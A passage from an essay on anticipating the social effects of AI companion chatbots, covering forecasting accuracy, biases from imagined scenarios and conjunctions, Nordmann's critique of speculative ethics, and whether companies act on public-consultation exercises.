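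Eleven of the 15 issues, or 73%, had at least a moderate effect. That is encouraging for a list of little-known issues, but the team was reviewing its own scan. The figures also cover only false alarms, not recall, which is the share of important issues that the scan caught. To calculate recall, someone would have to list the decade's important new conservation issues without looking at the 2009 list, then count how many were on it. Ten years may also be too short to rule out the three issues that had not emerged.

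The State of AI Report, an annual review, scores its own predictions more often. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, worded so that events can prove them false, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial ones. Neither figure means much unless we know how hard the predictions were, since a forecaster who makes only safe predictions can get nearly all of them right. The eight participants could also raise their score by making safe predictions, such as that some users will complain about the price.

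### Forecasters who expected too little

Professional forecasters do promise accuracy, so their record shows how hard it is to predict what AI will be able to do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but still underestimated it.

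| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
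| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

These misses are related. AI progress sped up in 2024, and a forecaster who expected it to slow down again would have been too low on nearly every item. Todd gives this as a main reason for his errors. Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one clear failure was on a test called Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

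Todd also assessed a scenario, *AI 2027*, which describes an unusually fast route to very powerful AI. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the most accurate accounts of the period, though many readers probably took it for science fiction. It underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. But *AI 2027* put dates on its events, as a forecast does, and the estimate concerns the speed of AI development. It doesn't show that people who write a story about a widower using a chatbot can foresee how chatbots will affect widowers.

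*Particip-AI* can be used to check how long a "long-term" horizon really is. Its 2024 survey asked people to imagine "Tech-X 10", an AI from five to ten years in the future. The survey described Tech-X 10 as having expert-level knowledge or better and being able to solve problems creatively, connect to the internet and other devices, read huge amounts of text within seconds, and follow any instruction.

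Counting from 2024, that meant AI in 2029 to 2034. Systems in late 2026 already match most of the description. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October. Chatbots could already control smart home devices when the survey came out, and reading long documents in seconds is now routine. The exception is "any instruction", since models refuse some requests and get others wrong. Most of the imagined capabilities therefore arrived at least two years before the earliest date. A company that had filed the answers about Tech-X 10 under "long-term risks" would now need to move them.

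The effects on society have been slower. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd says they were right. An organiser should therefore describe a capability directly instead of using a year to stand for it. "Suppose a chatbot could tell from your father's voice that he was ill" gives participants a clear condition that doesn't depend on a date. The organiser can then ask separately how long families would take to rely on the chatbot.

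### Imagined events seem more likely

Asking people to imagine an event can also change how likely they think it is. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a former champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game but did not change their predictions of the team's record. Explaining the event as well as imagining it made no further difference in either experiment.

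Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event's probability by how easily it comes to mind. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) recounts a similar finding by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter in 1982. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Sherman and colleagues think imagining an event can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. A workshop could therefore make a tearful phone call seem more probable and a gradual change in the insurance market seem less probable, even if participants learned nothing about either.

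Added detail can mislead people even when logic gives a definite answer. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the probability of an event in the following year. Half were asked about a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and the others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, even though the first event includes the second.

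Experts did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, each estimated the probability of one of two scenarios. One was a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the other was the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break with the invasion.

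Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The first group may not have thought of Poland, in which case the second group learned something from the longer version. But Tversky and Kahneman also showed both options in such pairs to the same people. They asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack *and* be over 55. Most (58%) chose the second, which can't be more likely because everyone it describes also fits the first.

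Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred, and that this higher figure then influences their answer. The widower's story shows how large the error can be. Let A be a quarrel with his daughter over the house and B the two of them losing touch. Suppose the chance of a quarrel is 10%, the chance that they lose touch after one is 30%, and the chance that they lose touch without one is 5%. Then:

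P(A and B) = 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

P(B) = 0.03 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.075

The story has a 3% chance of coming true, and the outcome has a 7.5% chance however it comes about. A reader caught up in the quarrel may think of the 30%, which is ten times the story's probability. Every added detail, such as the house being in Hull or the silence starting at Easter, makes the story more lifelike but can only lower its probability.

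Stories can also make people underestimate risk. Tversky and Kahneman warn that reasoning from scenarios biases people towards outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps and against outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. If a chatbot could cause serious harm in a hundred independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone who reads a story about any one of these could reasonably call it far-fetched and then wrongly conclude that the chatbot is safe.

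Tversky and Kahneman still think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but they object to using them as the main way to judge probability. The company can therefore ask for probabilities before anyone reads or writes a story, or ask people who never see one. The question should name the outcome without the plot, as in "Out of 1,000 users over 75, how many will speak to their children less often after a year?" Asking for frequencies is not enough by itself, though. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students for percentages of the men in the survey, 65% still gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one.

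### When an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, thinks people make a related mistake when they discuss the future. They begin with "if" and a technology that may never exist, and continue with "then" and a problem that needs attention now. As a result, "an imagined future overwhelms the present". One of his examples is the reasonable question of whether, if doctors could ever stop ageing, it would be murder to withhold the treatment. The shortened form implies that anyone who doubts such research will succeed is already an accomplice to murder.

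His main objection is that speculation wastes ethical concern, which is a scarce resource. While ethicists debated machines that read thoughts, they neglected deep-brain stimulation, which already affected patients' movements and moods. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, make the same complaint about nanotechnology and ask for "reality checks". They add that when social scientists show the public dramatic visions to get interesting answers, people can come away thinking that the technology is on its way. A workshop on chatbots that secretly plot against their owners could have that effect, and could also use up an afternoon the group might have spent on transcripts the company already stores.

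Philosophers have always used improbable cases, and Nordmann accepts visions of technology as a backdrop against which people can think about themselves and what they want. He objects when somebody presents the result as foresight. His criticism therefore applies to elicitation exercises that promise early warning, but largely not to those meant to reveal how people reason.

Nordmann and Rip cite the philosopher Rebecca Roache for the opposing view, that people should reflect as early as possible on profound changes that may come. The argument is stronger if attention depends on the stakes as well as the likelihood. A harm with a 1% chance of affecting 100,000 people has an expected toll of 1,000, twice that of a harm with a 50% chance of affecting 1,000. A group that discussed only likely harms would wrongly rank the second harm above the first. But if the true chance of the first harm is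 0.1%, its expected toll is only 100, and the experiments on imagination suggest that a vivid story can raise people's estimates of such chances.

Grunwald thinks speculation has a place in reflection on new technology, provided that people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He would call the result "explorative philosophy" rather than applied ethics, which guides decisions. In its records, the company could note beside each effect whether it has already happened with a similar product, follows from a feature the company is building, or needs a technology that does not exist.

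Nordmann wants to save attention for credible futures, but somebody has to decide which ones are credible, and the forecasting record shows that people can get this wrong. In 2006, Nick Bostrom argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years. Nordmann criticised him for this and called the prospect incredible. Twenty years later, AI solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, and Bostrom's advice looks sensible. Nordmann could answer that he also proposed judging a vision by whether it guides research that somebody is paying for now. Companion chatbots easily pass this test. By the same test, the group should spend more time on a chatbot that mentions its subscription price when a user sounds lonely than on one that truly falls in love.

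### Whether anyone acts on the results

Even an accurate warning has no effect if the company ignores it. *Ten Years On* looked at what 12 conservation organisations had done about the 15 issues. The share working on an issue had risen for nine and fallen for six. The scan may have contributed to the rises, but so may news coverage, which was widespread for microplastics by 2019. A fair test would compare the listed issues with similar ones that the scan had considered and left out.

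For AI, the limited evidence mostly concerns written statements and forms. The research impact statements that Barnett and Diakopoulos describe tend to list only benefits, which gives a funder nothing to act on. A fairness form filled in to satisfy a client is little more useful to a company. The best evidence of real change comes from six readers of sticky stories who reported what they had done, but nobody checked their reports.

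If the company has, say, 20 product teams, it could get better evidence by comparing them. Each team would write down its planned features and launch date. Ten teams, chosen at random, would hold the exercise before fixing the design, and the other ten would hold it afterwards. If the first ten drop or change many more features before launch than the others, the exercise has influenced decisions. The company should check again a year later, because a team may add a safeguard and quietly remove it six months later after finding that it reduces subscriptions.

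Critics also worry that taking part helps the company more than the participants. Nordmann and Rip observe that people study the ethics of nanotechnology partly to build trust and anticipate objections, and that discussing its effects makes its promise more credible. The most visionary promoters are therefore the first to call for ethical debate. Similarly, the company could advertise that it "listened to carers and bereaved people" and still launch the chatbot exactly as planned.

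Imagining the benefits of a product may make participants more likely to buy it. In the study by Gregory and colleagues, homeowners who had imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. Imagining how a chatbot could comfort a lonely father might have the same effect, which is a reason not to share the list of participants with sales staff.

The company can answer the charge by stating before the exercise which decisions are still open, and publishing afterwards what it did about each proposal. If participants ask it to stop messaging users who have been away for a day, and it continues because the messages bring in money, it should publish that reason.
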